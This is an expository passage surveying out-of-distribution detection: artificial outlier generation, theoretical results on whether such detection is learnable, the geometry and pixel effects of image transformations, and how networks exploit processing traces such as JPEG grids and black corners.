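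The outliers depend on how the developer records the data, as they do with the density thresholds that Le Lan and Dinh criticise. A q that is uniform in x is not uniform in x², so choosing a uniform q for each can give different outliers. The developer can avoid this by choosing q once and converting it along with p when switching from x to x².

Rejecting low-density examples can also be the wrong policy if outliers often fall where the data are dense. El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, give an example with three events that have probabilities of 6%, 9% and 85% under p. The detector may reject at most 10% of ID examples, so it can reject either of the two rarer events but not both. If an intruder produces the three events with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 97%, rejecting the rarest event catches 1% of intrusions, while rejecting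 the next rarest catches 2%. An intruder who has watched legitimate users might well imitate their most common behaviour.

### Why uniform noise teaches so little about images

Uniform sampling is practical for 12 measurements but not for the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour image. Suppose the training images filled half the range of each value. A uniform draw would land in that half for all 3,072 values with probability (1/2)^3,072, or about 10^−925. No realistic number of draws would put an outlier inside the region the training images fill, or close to its edge.

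Training therefore doesn't push the classifier to find that edge. The classifier could accept a box covering 90% of each range, which has about 10^784 times the volume of the region that holds the data. Noise would still land in that box with a probability of about 10^−141, so the mistake wouldn't raise the training loss.

A classifier can reject noise even more simply by checking only the difference between neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, whereas two independent uniform values differ by a third of the range on average. This check can reject practically all the noise, but it would still accept most photographs of house numbers and bicycles.

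This is consistent with the level-set theorem, which concerns the best possible classifier at a chosen threshold. If the data are spread fairly evenly over half of each range, p is about 10^925 times the uniform density q there. With equal weights, the classifier only has to separate regions where p/q is above 1 from those where it is below. To separate the denser parts of the data from the sparser ones, ρ would have to be near 10^925 and the ID examples would need a weight of about 10^−925, a calculation that no finite sample of noise could support.

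### Other ways to draw outliers

Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, survey the alternatives, mainly for data in tables. They sort the generators into four families:

- Sampling from a distribution. The program may draw uniformly from a box or sphere around the data, from the far tails of a Gaussian, or from an estimate of the data's own density. It may also train a generator network with a penalty for producing examples where the data are dense.
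- Shifting real examples. The program adds noise, or finds examples at the edge of the data and pushes them outwards. Rotation and warping are similar in that they also start from a real image and alter it.
- Recombining real values. The program draws each attribute separately from the data, so that one patient's height may appear with another's weight. Each value is ordinary, but the combination may not be.
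- Negative selection, a method modelled on the immune system. The program moves a set of spheres away from the data and from each other until they cover the empty space, then uses their centres as outliers.

Steinbuss and Böhm compared 11 generators on 16 datasets with between 5 and 166 attributes. They trained support vector machines with each kind of artificial outlier, then tested them on real outliers and on all the artificial kinds. They scored the detectors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the predicted and true labels, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for guessing. The table gives average scores for some of the generators. A high score in the last column means the outliers are easy to detect.

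| Source of outliers | Score of detectors trained on them | Score of detectors tested on them |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fitted to each attribute separately | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Real examples with scaled Gaussian noise | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Recombined values | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Edge examples pushed outwards | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Uniform in a box | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Far tails of a Gaussian | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Real examples with a little uniform noise | 0.11 | 0.05 |
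| Real outliers | – | 0.21 |

Uniform outliers are much easier to detect than real ones, and they train weaker detectors than several alternatives. Detectors trained on them also tended to score lower as the number of attributes grew. The rank correlation between the number of attributes and the detector's score was −0.28 for the uniform box, the most negative of any generator, and 0.05 for the fitted Gaussian. This is consistent with the argument about volume, although even 166 attributes is far fewer than 3,072. The training scores combine tests on real and artificial outliers, so they don't measure success on real ones alone. The best generator also varied with the dataset.

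Outliers can also be too close to the data. If q equals p, the formula gives c*(x) = π for every image, and the classifier learns nothing. Steinbuss and Böhm suggest that this closeness may partly explain why real examples with a little uniform noise scored low.

The number of outliers also matters. If a program simply pools the two samples, with ten outliers for every ID example, the best classifier accepts an image only when p is more than ten times q. Steinbuss and Böhm are surprised that many inventors of generators don't discuss this.

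It is possible to correct for q if its density is known. El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe a method by Hempstalk, Frank and Witten that runs the classifier's formula backwards:

p(x) = q(x) · ((1−π)/π) · c*(x)/(1 − c*(x))

The result is an estimate of p itself, which in principle no longer depends on the developer's choice of q, as long as q covers the region in question. This correction isn't available for most altered photographs. For example, if q consists of images rotated by 90 degrees, q(x) equals p evaluated at x rotated back, so calculating q(x) already requires knowing p.

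### An opponent who may choose any q

The outliers a detector meets in use may follow a distribution nothing like the q used in training. El-Yaniv and Nisenson model the worst case as a game. One player, who knows p exactly, chooses a detector that rejects at most a fraction δ of ID examples. An opponent then sees the detector's rule and chooses any distribution of outliers.

If the detector's rule is deterministic, the opponent repeats one example that the detector accepts, so the detector catches no outliers. A random rule that rejects every possible ID example with probability δ does slightly better, because it catches at least that share of outliers whatever the opponent does. With δ = 5%, the guarantee is 5%, the same as guessing. Perfect knowledge of p is therefore not enough for a useful guarantee against every q.

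El-Yaniv and Nisenson obtain more useful guarantees by limiting the opponent, for instance to distributions that differ from p by at least a given amount. They also show when rejecting low-density points is the best deterministic policy in the worst case. Roughly, whenever the opponent can favour a common event over a rare one, it must also be able to favour the rare one at least as strongly, and it must be able to swap the probabilities of equally common events.

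### The learnability theorems

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use a less demanding standard. They compare an algorithm with the best classifier it could have chosen, so it doesn't have to succeed where every classifier fails. The algorithm receives only ID examples and must choose a classifier h from a fixed set H, such as all the classifiers that a network of a given size can represent. It is also given a collection of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions, but not which pair applies.

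Let R_in(h) be the classifier's error on ID images and R_out(h) its error on OOD images. If a share α of the test images is OOD, the total error is

R_α(h) = (1−α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h).

OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected error comes within ε(n) of the lowest error in H after n examples, where ε(n) shrinks to zero and is the same for every pair in the collection. Fang and colleagues mainly consider the case in which α is unknown and may take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. They prove that learning then requires, for every pair and every such α,

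inf R_α(h) = (1−α) · inf R_in(h) + α · inf R_out(h),

where "inf" means the lowest error that classifiers in H can reach or approach. In other words, a single classifier must be able to come arbitrarily close to the best result on ID images and the best result on OOD images at the same time. The condition is necessary because ID examples contain no information about α, so the algorithm has to choose one classifier that works for every α. If the collection contains just one pair, with every possible α, the condition is also sufficient.

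Overlap between the ID and OOD distributions can break the condition. Suppose the only image both distributions produce is a blurred one, which makes up 20% of ID images and 50% of OOD images. Accepting everything gives zero error on ID images, and rejecting everything gives zero error on OOD images, so the right-hand side is zero. If half the test images are OOD, accepting the blurred image adds 25% to the total error and rejecting it adds 10%, so the left-hand side is at least 10%. If only a tenth are OOD, accepting it adds 5% and rejecting it adds 18%. The better choice therefore depends on the proportion of test images that are OOD, which the algorithm can't learn from its data.

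Fang and colleagues turn this into a general impossibility theorem. If the collection contains every possible pair, OOD detection is not learnable for any H containing two classifiers that divide images into ID and OOD differently. For one-class detectors built from standard fully connected networks, a single overlapping pair in the collection prevents learning. The theorem means that no algorithm can approach the best available error in every case, though such detectors may still be useful. Fang and colleagues suspect that some overlapping cases are learnable when there are several ID classes.

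Removing all overlap is not enough either. Suppose the collection contains every pair with disjoint supports. Learning is still impossible if H meets three conditions:

- For every image x, some classifier in H rejects x.
- The VC dimension of H is finite. This is the largest number of images that the classifiers in H can divide into ID and OOD in every possible way.
- There is no limit to the number of images a classifier in H can accept. In symbols, sup |{x : h(x) is an ID label}| = ∞.

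This is surprising because a finite VC dimension normally makes classification learnable, and ordinary neural networks of a fixed size have one. Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the problem is not just choosing a threshold.

The theorems also apply to training on synthetic outliers. A program that rotates training images and learns to reject the rotated copies still has data only from in-distribution examples. Rotation can help if it reflects a correct assumption about which outliers will occur, but it doesn't supply observations of them.

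### Restrictions that make learning possible

Fang and colleagues find several restrictions under which learning is possible:

- There are finitely many possible images, and the supports are disjoint. A one-class detector can then learn if and only if H contains every possible way of dividing the images, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. (This assumes that H contains the classifier that accepts everything and can reject any given image.)
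- There are finitely many possible ID distributions, and the image space is bounded. Learning is possible if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single classifier in H can come arbitrarily close to the best result both on that distribution and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it.
- An equal mixture of the ID and OOD distributions has a density between 1/b and b relative to a fixed measure μ of finite size. Learning is possible if H also contains an error-free classifier for every pair and has limited capacity.
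- A gap of at least a known width separates the ID and OOD supports in a closed, bounded space, and the ID classes are themselves learnable. A detector based on distances to the nearest training examples then approaches the best possible error.

Stored images satisfy the first restriction because the number of possible files is finite, about 10^7,398 at 32 by 32 pixels. But the guarantee means little in practice, because an algorithm could meet it by accepting only images it has already seen, which works once it has seen nearly every image that p is likely to produce. The restriction involving μ matters more for choosing outliers. It effectively brings back a reference distribution, because it limits how far the OOD images can concentrate in a region with small measure under μ.

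In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) examine whether the negative results come from too strict a requirement. Fang and colleagues require one error bound to hold for every pair after the same number of examples, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learning. They also consider non-uniform learning, in which the algorithm may draw as many ID examples as it needs for a given pair, as long as it eventually stops.

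Disjoint supports are not enough even for this easier task, no matter which classifiers the algorithm may choose from. Suppose an ID source produces a million different numbers between 0 and 1 equally often, while the OOD source always produces one other number in that range. After 1,000 examples, the algorithm can't distinguish the OOD number from the ID numbers it hasn't seen. If it accepts unseen numbers, it may accept every outlier, but if it rejects them, it rejects about 99.9% of ID examples. More data would solve this case, but the algorithm isn't given the number of values the source can produce, which could be a trillion instead of a million. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, for any algorithm, some pair of ID and OOD distributions leads to an expected error of at least α(1−α), which is 25% when half the test images are OOD.

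Their proof also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues (2022) that OOD detection is learnable whenever H contains an error-free classifier for every pair and is simple enough for ordinary classification. The counterexample uses classifiers that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except one. This set has a VC dimension of only 1, because no classifier in it can reject two numbers.

Garov and Chaudhuri also prove several positive results. If the ID support is convex and p has a density, the algorithm can accept the convex hull of its examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. This hull lies inside the ID support, so a detector that accepts only points in the hull never accepts an outlier from a disjoint support. But convexity is implausible for raw photographs, because it would make the average of any two training images ID, including a half-transparent dog laid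 over a half-transparent ship.

If a gap wider than τ separates the supports, the algorithm can accept everything within τ of a training example. It never accepts an outlier, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all ID images. Uniform learning is also possible if the ID support has a known maximum diameter, but the number of examples can be enormous. Covering a ball of diameter 4τ in 3,072 dimensions takes at least 2^3,072 balls of radius τ, or about 10^925. Real photographs occupy far less of the space than a full ball, so learning them may take far fewer examples, but the theorem doesn't provide an estimate.

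A gap isn't necessary if either the ID or the OOD density is smooth, meaning that the density f satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C · ‖x − y‖^γ for known constants C and γ. A smooth OOD density that is zero on the ID support must stay low nearby, so few outliers can be very close to an ID image, and the algorithm can again accept small balls around its examples. If the ID density is smooth instead, the algorithm estimates it and accepts the regions where it is high enough. Either way, the developer must know C and γ before training, just as the gap method requires τ. The developer can't determine the width of the gap or the smoothness of the OOD density from the ID images alone.

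## The image transformations and what each one changes

When developers make outliers by transforming their own images, the transformation and its strength, such as the angle of a rotation, determine the reference distribution q. A shifting transformation is one that developers assume moves images out of the training distribution. In *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021) choose from shifts, rotation, blur, sharpening, colour changes, noise and erased patches, and find that the best choice depends on the training data.

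Geometric transformations move the content around the frame, while pixelwise transformations change colours and leave everything in place. The examples below follow one pixel of a 32 by 32 photograph of a dog, which shows a brass tag on its collar. Coordinates are in pixels from the centre of the image, with x to the right and y upwards, so pixel centres lie at −15.5, −14.5 and so on up to 15.5. The tag is at (10.5, 3.5).

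### Rotation

An anticlockwise rotation by an angle θ about the centre moves the point (x, y) to

x′ = x · cos θ − y · sin θ
y′ = x · sin θ + y · cos θ

A 90° rotation moves the tag to (−3.5, 10.5), which is another pixel centre. A 45° rotation moves it to (4.95, 9.90), which lies between pixel centres, so the program has to estimate the colours of the pixels around that point.

Rotation preserves distances and angles, so every shape in the picture stays the same apart from any part that leaves the frame. Only directions relative to the frame change. The angle of rotation sets the strength, but a larger angle doesn't always make a picture look stranger. A quarter turn makes the horizon vertical, but a half turn makes it horizontal again. A program that draws angles evenly from −180° to 180° leaves 2.8% of its images within 5° of upright.

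Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) note in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* that people usually photograph objects upright, so a viewer can generally tell how far a picture is rotated unless it shows only round objects. Jenni, Jin and Favaro (2020) point out in *Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics* that, in a dataset of faces, a network can recognise a rotation from a small part of the picture, such as one eye or the mouth.

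### Affine maps

An affine map multiplies the coordinates by a 2 by 2 matrix and adds a shift:

x′ = ax + by + c
y′ = dx + ey + f

The matrix contains a, b, d and e, and the shift is (c, f). These six parameters can produce rotation, scaling, shear (slanting), mirror reflection, shifts and any combination of them. With a = 1.2, b = 0.5, c = −2, d = 0, e = 0.8 and f = 1, the tag moves to (12.35, 3.8).

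An affine map keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel, and the midpoint of a line remains its midpoint. Angles and lengths can change. In this example, horizontal edges stay horizontal but vertical edges lean to 58°. All areas change by the same factor, ae − bd, which is 0.96 here. If this number is negative, the map also mirrors the image.

An affine map can combine rotation, shift, scaling and shear, each with its own strength. *AET vs. AED* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) samples a rotation of up to 180° either way, a shift of up to 20% of the image's height and width, a scale between 0.7 and 1.3, and a shear of up to 30°. The result also depends on the origin. If a program measures coordinates from a corner, a rotation by 50° moves the centre of a 32-pixel image from (16, 16) to about (−2.0, 22.5), which is outside the frame. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020)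 therefore re-centres the image, and applies the shift, shear, scaling and rotation one after another to make re-centring simpler.

### Projective maps

A projective map can reproduce the change of perspective when someone photographs a flat surface from a new position. It multiplies the coordinates (x, y, 1) by a 3 by 3 matrix and then divides by the third result:

x′ = (ax + by + c) / (gx + hy + i)
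y′ = (dx + ey + f) / (gx + hy + i)

Doubling all nine numbers doubles the numerators and the denominator, so the map stays the same. A program can therefore set i to 1, which leaves eight free parameters.

The division makes parallel lines converge. Suppose a, e and i are 1, h is 0.02 and the rest are zero, so the map divides both coordinates by 1 + 0.02y. The tag's coordinates shrink by a factor of 1.07, to (9.81, 3.27). Two vertical lines at x = −10.5 and x = 10.5 start 21 pixels apart. After the map, their points from the bottom edge of the image are 30.9 pixels apart, and their points from the top edge are 15.9 pixels apart. If extended, the lines would meet at (0, 50). They are still straight, but a projective map does not generally preserve parallels, angles or midpoints.

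The numbers g and h are awkward to choose directly, so Zhang, Qi and colleagues set the strength by shifting each of the image's four corners by up to 12.5% of its height and width, which is 4 pixels in a 32-pixel image. The corners' eight coordinates are exactly enough to determine the map. They also scale the image by 0.8 to 1.2 and rotate it by a random multiple of 90°. *Learning Local Implicit Fourier Representation for Image Warping* (2022) instead draws separate values for shear, rotation, scale, shift and projection.

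### Warping

Warping moves every point by its own amount:

x′ = x + u(x, y)
y′ = y + v(x, y)

The pair (u, v) is the displacement field. A simple example is the fisheye effect in *Functional Indirection Neural Estimator for Better Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2022), which multiplies both coordinates by 1 + sr, where r is the distance from the centre and s is the strength. The tag is 11.07 pixels from the centre, so with s = 0.01 it moves outwards by 11%, to (11.66, 3.89). A vertical line through the tag bends because its ends are farther from the centre than its middle and move more. The line's x coordinate becomes 11.60 halfway up the image and 12.47 at the top.

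Warps can also be random. Jenni and colleagues place control points on a regular grid and shift each one by a random amount, typically up to a tenth of the image's size in each direction. A polyharmonic spline, which fits a smooth surface through the shifted points, then fills in the displacements between them. A small patch of the warped image looks much like a patch seen from a slightly different angle, so a network needs a larger area to detect the warp.

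Warping can bend straight lines, but it preserves neighbourhoods if the displacements change gradually enough. Its strength therefore depends on the spacing of the control points as well as the size of the shifts. In a 32-pixel image, the largest shift is 3.2 pixels. If two control points 8 pixels apart each move that far towards the other, they end up 1.6 pixels apart and stay in order. If they start 4 pixels apart, they cross, and the image folds over itself.

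### How the geometric families nest

A rotation is an affine map with a = e = cos θ, b = −sin θ, d = sin θ and no shift. An affine map is a projective map with g = h = 0 and i = 1. A projective map is in turn a kind of warp, as long as its denominator stays positive throughout the image, because the displacement is simply the new position minus the old one. For affine maps, *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) gives this displacement as

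u = (a − 1)x + by + c
v = dx + (e − 1)y + f

In the affine example, the tag's displacement is (1.85, 0.3), which takes it from (10.5, 3.5) to (12.35, 3.8).

The families are nested as formulas, but a program that draws random warps won't necessarily produce examples of the narrower ones. Turning the dog upside down moves the tag 22 pixels, while the random warp can shift a control point by only 3.2 pixels in each direction. The outliers used to train a detector on such warps therefore include no upside-down dogs.

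### Pixelwise changes, blur and sharpening

A pixelwise change computes each pixel's new colour from its old colour alone. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and the brass tag has red 0.8, green 0.6 and blue 0.2.

- Inversion replaces each value v with 1 − v. The tag becomes (0.2, 0.4, 0.8), which is blue.
- A contrast change replaces v with 0.5 + k(v − 0.5), where k is the strength. With k = 0.5 the tag becomes the duller (0.65, 0.55, 0.35). With k = 2 the formula gives (1.1, 0.7, −0.1), which the program has to clip to (1, 0.7, 0). Setting k to 0 makes the whole image grey, and setting it to −1 inverts it.
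- A hue shift moves each colour around the colour wheel. A shift of 120° gives red's value to green, green's to blue and blue's to red, so the tag turns green, at (0.2, 0.8, 0.6).
- Gaussian noise adds σz to each value, where z is a fresh draw from a standard Gaussian and σ is the strength. With σ = 0.1 and draws of 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, the tag becomes (0.85, 0.48, 0.23).

All these changes preserve positions, although a strong enough one can hide an object. In *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, Volpi and Murino (2019) use a set of mostly pixelwise changes that includes 20 levels of brightness, 20 of contrast and 30 for each colour channel. Chaining three changes from this set gives about 9.4 million combinations. They want every combination to be a covariate shift, which they call content-preserving, but they rely on simple colour changes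 and short chains rather than checking each one.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so it isn't pixelwise. Suppose dark fur with a red value of 0.2 surrounds the tag. Averaging over a 3 by 3 square lowers the tag's red value from 0.8 to 0.27. A larger square would lower it further, so the size of the neighbourhood sets the strength of the blur. Sharpening does the opposite. It subtracts the blurred copy from the original and adds a multiple of the difference to the original. With a multiple of 1, the tag's red value would be 1.33, which the program clips to 1.

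### Operations that break the layout

Other operations keep small areas of an image realistic but disrupt the arrangement of the whole. Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Data Augmentation*, define several:

- Jigsaw cuts the image into a K by K grid of patches and shuffles them.
- Stitching joins half of one image to half of another.
- Cutout erases a random patch whose height and width are between a third and a half of the image's. Sinha and colleagues fill it with the patch's average colour, while the original version fills it with zeros.
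- CutMix fills a patch of the same kind with the matching patch of another image.
- Mixup blends two whole images, usually in roughly equal parts.

With K = 2, a jigsaw might swap the top-right quarter with the bottom-left one and move the tag to (−5.5, −12.5). The shuffle leaves every colour value unchanged and separates at most 64 of the image's 1,984 pairs of neighbouring pixels. A network that relies mainly on small areas may therefore detect little change except at the seams.

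Jenni and colleagues shuffled the tiles of a 4 by 4 grid and trained a network to paint over the joins, so that the seams were harder to see. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the shuffled pictures from the features of a network trained to label ImageNet photographs. The classifier was only 78% accurate, although the pictures look plainly wrong to a person.

### Which images each family moves outside

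Whether a transformation moves an image outside the training distribution can depend on the image's source. In the table, "outside" means the source would rarely or never produce such an image. The entries are plausible judgements rather than measurements.

| Transformation | Plausibly outside afterwards | Plausibly still inside |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 90° | Street scenes, where the ground is nearly always at the bottom | Satellite images, which often have no natural top |
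| Affine: enlarging by 30% | Passport photographs, where rules limit the size of the head | Holiday photographs, taken from many distances |
| Projective: strong change of perspective | Flatbed scans of printed pages | Phone photographs of posters, taken from many angles |
| Pixelwise: inversion | Portraits in natural colour | Screenshots of text from devices in light and dark mode |
| Warping: random displacements | Photographs of buildings with straight edges | Photographs of smoke |

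Jenni and colleagues give satellite and cell images as examples of data without a clear orientation, and Gidaris and colleagues note that object size varies a lot in ordinary photographs. The strength of the transformation also matters, since a passport photograph enlarged by 1% would probably still meet the rules.

### Empty corners and interpolation

A quarter turn rearranges an image's pixels without changing their colour values. Gidaris and colleagues do this by transposing the image (swapping its rows and columns) and flipping it. Inversion replaces each stored value v, from 0 to 255, with 255 − v. Neither operation leaves traces of processing, but most other transformations do. Doubling the contrast, for example, leaves about every second brightness level unused, which a program can detect without knowing what the picture shows.

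Rotating a square image by 45° leaves four empty corners that take up 3 − 2√2 of the frame, or 17.2%, which is about 176 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. Many programs fill these corners with black. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) instead fills each empty pixel with the colour of the nearest pixel in the rotated image, which leaves streaks of repeated colour.

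The rest of the rotated picture needs interpolation, which estimates the colours between pixels. The program works backwards, as Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015) describe in *Spatial Transformer Networks*. For each pixel of the new image, it finds the matching point (x, y) in the original and estimates the colour there, so it never misses a pixel that should have a colour.

The new pixel closest to the tag's new position is at (4.5, 9.5). Its matching point in the original is (9.90, 3.54), which lies between four pixels. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest of the four, at (9.5, 3.5), which shows fur. No other pixel in the new image is copied from the tag either, so the tag disappears.

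Bilinear interpolation averages the four pixels instead, giving more weight to the closer ones:

colour = Σ U(m, n) · max(0, 1 − |x − m|) · max(0, 1 − |y − n|)

Here U(m, n) is the colour of the original pixel at (m, n). The tag has a weight of 0.385, so the new pixel's red value is 0.43, and the tag remains visible as a faint smudge. At this pixel, the averaging also reduces any independent pixel noise by about 30%. The amount of smoothing depends on where each point falls between the original pixels, so it varies across the image in a regular pattern.

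Better interpolation preserves more detail when an image is rotated. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* uses a three-pass method, which rotates an image by shearing it three times and keeps more fine detail than bilinear interpolation. *Training or Architecture?* (2021) found that a classifier's accuracy at the worst rotation angle could differ by more than 20% between interpolation methods.

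### Networks that learn the traces

If every training outlier has black corners or slightly smoothed pixels and no in-distribution image does, a network can tell the two apart without learning anything about unusual content. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut. A network that relies on it may miss real outliers, which don't have these traces.

The best evidence comes from networks that estimate a photograph's rotation angle. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026) tested whether black corners helped. Including them in training and testing, instead of cropping them away, reduced one network's average error from 1.24° to 0.86°, but made practically no difference for a second network (1.23° against 1.24°). Networks trained for other tasks can also adapt to filling. In *Deep-Learning-Enabled Fast Optical Identification and Characterization of Two-Dimensional Materials*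 (2019), a network trained on randomly rotated microscope images developed internal features that responded to the edge of the image, apparently to compensate for the filling.

Cropping the corners didn't remove the faint grid that JPEG compression leaves in a photograph. JPEG files store photographs in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and the grid these blocks form rotates with the photograph. One of Woehrer's networks, trained on about 117,000 photographs, had an average error of 2.84°. When Woehrer saved the rotated test images as JPEGs again, which added an upright grid, the error rose to 24.45° and about three-quarters of the network's answers were within 2° of a multiple of 90°.

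Two further tests support this explanation. Woehrer saved pictures of random texture, which have no right way up, as JPEGs before rotating them. A network that uses the grid can recover the angle only up to a quarter turn, because the grid looks the same after each one. The network's answers were within 5° of the grid's angle for 12.9% of textures without a grid, 42.1% with the faint grid of a high-quality JPEG and 96.1% with the stronger grid of a low-quality one, compared with 11.1% expected by chance. Woehrer then blurred away the original grid in ordinary photographs and added a new one 20° out of line with the content. Two networks followed the new grid in 97% of the images but still chose the correct quarter turn in about 90%. They were using the content for the rough orientation and the grid for the exact angle.

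Networks that chose among 360 one-degree classes relied on the grid much more than networks that predicted coordinates for the angle. When Woehrer re-saved the images, the coordinate networks' errors rose by at most 1.2°. The effect was also small with only 1,474 training photographs. These networks estimated angles, but an outlier detector trained to separate tilted photographs from upright ones would have an even easier shortcut, because it would only need to detect that the grid was tilted.

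*Efficient Rotation Invariance in Deep Neural Networks through Artificial Mental Rotation* (2023) checked whether a rotation-correcting network needed the traces that digital rotation leaves, by testing it on two printed pictures, each photographed at 12 angles. The network still corrected the rotation, and was more precise on a picture of a bell than on one of a dog. This shows that it could use the content of an image, but two pictures are too few to establish how much it normally relied on the traces.

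### Removing the traces

Cropping is the usual way to remove empty corners. After a 45° turn, the largest upright square without any filling covers only half the original area. Enlarging it back to full size makes everything in it 41% larger, which could reveal the rotation unless the developer also crops the ID images. Small angles require much less cropping. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) enlarges the image eightfold, turns it by 5°, trims 20 pixels from each side (2.5 pixels at the original scale) and shrinks it again. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) describes another option, a "black canvas", which adds a black border before the turn. This preserves all the content, but the shape of the border remains a clue to the rotation.

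For the JPEG grid, Woehrer saved every training image again after rotation, at a random quality, and chose the interpolation method at random. For one type of network, the average error on re-saved test images was 24.13° without these steps and 3.76° with them. Networks trained this way also largely ignored a misplaced grid, which attracted at most 6% of their answers. (This excludes networks that predicted the angle as a single number, most of which failed to learn the task.)

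Another approach is to add the same traces to the unaltered images. Jenni and colleagues trained one network to repaint patches of images and another to recognise the altered images. To stop the second network from simply detecting traces of repainting, they also had the first network reproduce a patch in some of the unaltered images. When the second network's features were used to classify objects, accuracy was 76.2% with this precaution and 69.5% without it.

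## Training a network on transformed images

Developers use transformed images to train detectors in two ways. The first is to train a network to identify which transformation was applied to an image, then flag images on which it does this poorly. The second is to train the network to treat transformed images as outliers. The first method requires only that the network can tell the transformed versions apart, while the second also assumes that they lie outside the training distribution. Researchers developed the main methods between 2018 and 2021, mostly on small photographs, but many newer detectors start from large pretrained networks.

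### Naming the transformation

Golan and El-Yaniv train the network in their one-class detector to identify which of 72 transformations produced an image. Each transformation flips the image or leaves it alone, shifts it up, down or not at all, shifts it left, right or not at all, and rotates it by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, which gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations. Each shift moves the image by a quarter of its width or height (8 pixels in a CIFAR photograph), and a reflection of the image fills the gap. Applying all 72 transformations to the 5,000 training images of dogs in CIFAR-10 produces 360,000 images.

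To score a new image, the detector applies each of the 72 combinations and records the probability that the network assigns to the combination applied. The simplest score is the average of these probabilities. Suppose a smaller version of the detector uses only the four turns. If an image of a dog gets 95%, 90%, 85% and 90%, its score is 90%. If an image of a bicycle gets 60%, 30%, 20% and 50%, its score is 40%, so the detector ranks it as more unusual than the dog.

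A network may confuse some combinations even on ordinary dogs, and the main score allows for this. For each combination, Golan and El-Yaniv fit a Dirichlet distribution (a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1) to the network's outputs on the training images. The score measures how well the outputs for a new image fit these distributions:

n(x) = Σ_i Σ_j (α_ij − 1) · log y_j(T_i(x))

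Here T_i(x) is the image after combination i, y_j is the probability the network assigns to combination j, and the α_ij are the parameters of the fitted distributions.

This detector had a mean AUROC of 86.0% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 64.8% for the best earlier method tested. On larger photographs of cats and dogs, it reached 88.8%, compared with 52.5%. It did less well when the normal class contained more varied images. Its mean for the CIFAR-100 superclasses was 78.7%, with only 58.0% for invertebrates other than insects. Golan and El-Yaniv also tried blurring, sharpening and changing the brightness curve, but these made detection worse. They suspect that such changes remove features the network needs.

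### Why failure to name a transformation signals novelty

The best possible network for this task follows Bayes' rule, as Bergman and Hoshen (2020) explain in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*. With only the four turns, the probability that it assigns to the correct one is

p(x) / (p(x) + p(x₉₀) + p(x₁₈₀) + p(x₂₇₀)),

where x₉₀ is the image x after a 90° turn, and so on. Suppose the density at each turned version of an upright dog is one ten-thousandth of the density at the original. The network then names the turn with a probability of 1/1.0003, or 99.97%. The formula compares an image only with turned copies of itself, never with other images.

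A perfect network would therefore give a very low score to an upside-down photograph of a dog, even though it is ID under the task reading. For a bicycle, all four densities are about zero, so the formula becomes 0/0 and gives no reason to expect the network to fail. Bergman and Hoshen point out that the score can therefore vary widely among outliers. For example, a network that had learned to look for the sky could correctly identify the rotation of a bicycle under a blue sky, and the detector would miss the outlier.

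In practice the method works when the network relies on features of the normal class. Golan and El-Yaniv tested this on handwritten digits, using only two versions of each image at a time:

- With 3 as the normal digit and a horizontal flip, the network easily learned to distinguish a 3 from its mirror image. It could not do the same for an 8, which looks much the same after a flip, and the AUROC was 95.7%.
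- With 8 as the normal digit and the same flip, there was little for the network to learn. The AUROC against 3s was 64.6%.
- With 8 as the normal digit and a shift of 7 pixels, the AUROC against 3s rose to 91.9%.

The shift result is harder to explain, because a person can spot a shifted 3 as easily as a shifted 8. The network must have relied on something about the shape of an 8 as well as on its position. In another test, a program gradually altered a picture of a 0 to raise the score it got from a network trained on 3s, and the 0 began to look like a 3. This supports the idea that the network learns what normal images look like, at least for simple digits.

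### Distances and random affine maps

Bergman and Hoshen tried to make the naming score more reliable for images unlike the training data. Their network turns each transformed image into a list of features. It learns to gather the features for each transformation m around a centre c_m and to keep the groups apart. If d_m is the distance from an image's features to c_m, the probability of transformation m is

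(e^(−d_m²) + ε) / Σ_k (e^(−d_k²) + ε).

The small constant ε matters for images far from every centre. Suppose there are two transformations, and an image's squared distances from their centres are 100 and 105. Without ε, the network would assign the closer one a probability of 99.3%, even though the image is a poor match for both. If ε is one-millionth, the two probabilities are practically equal. The anomaly score is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities assigned to the correct transformations, so uncertainty raises the score.

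Bergman and Hoshen's detector had a mean AUROC of 88.2% on one-class CIFAR-10 with Golan and El-Yaniv's 72 combinations. Bergman and Hoshen also reran the earlier detector without its Dirichlet step and got 81.6%. Golan and El-Yaniv had described the score without this step as only slightly worse, so the step may matter more than they thought.

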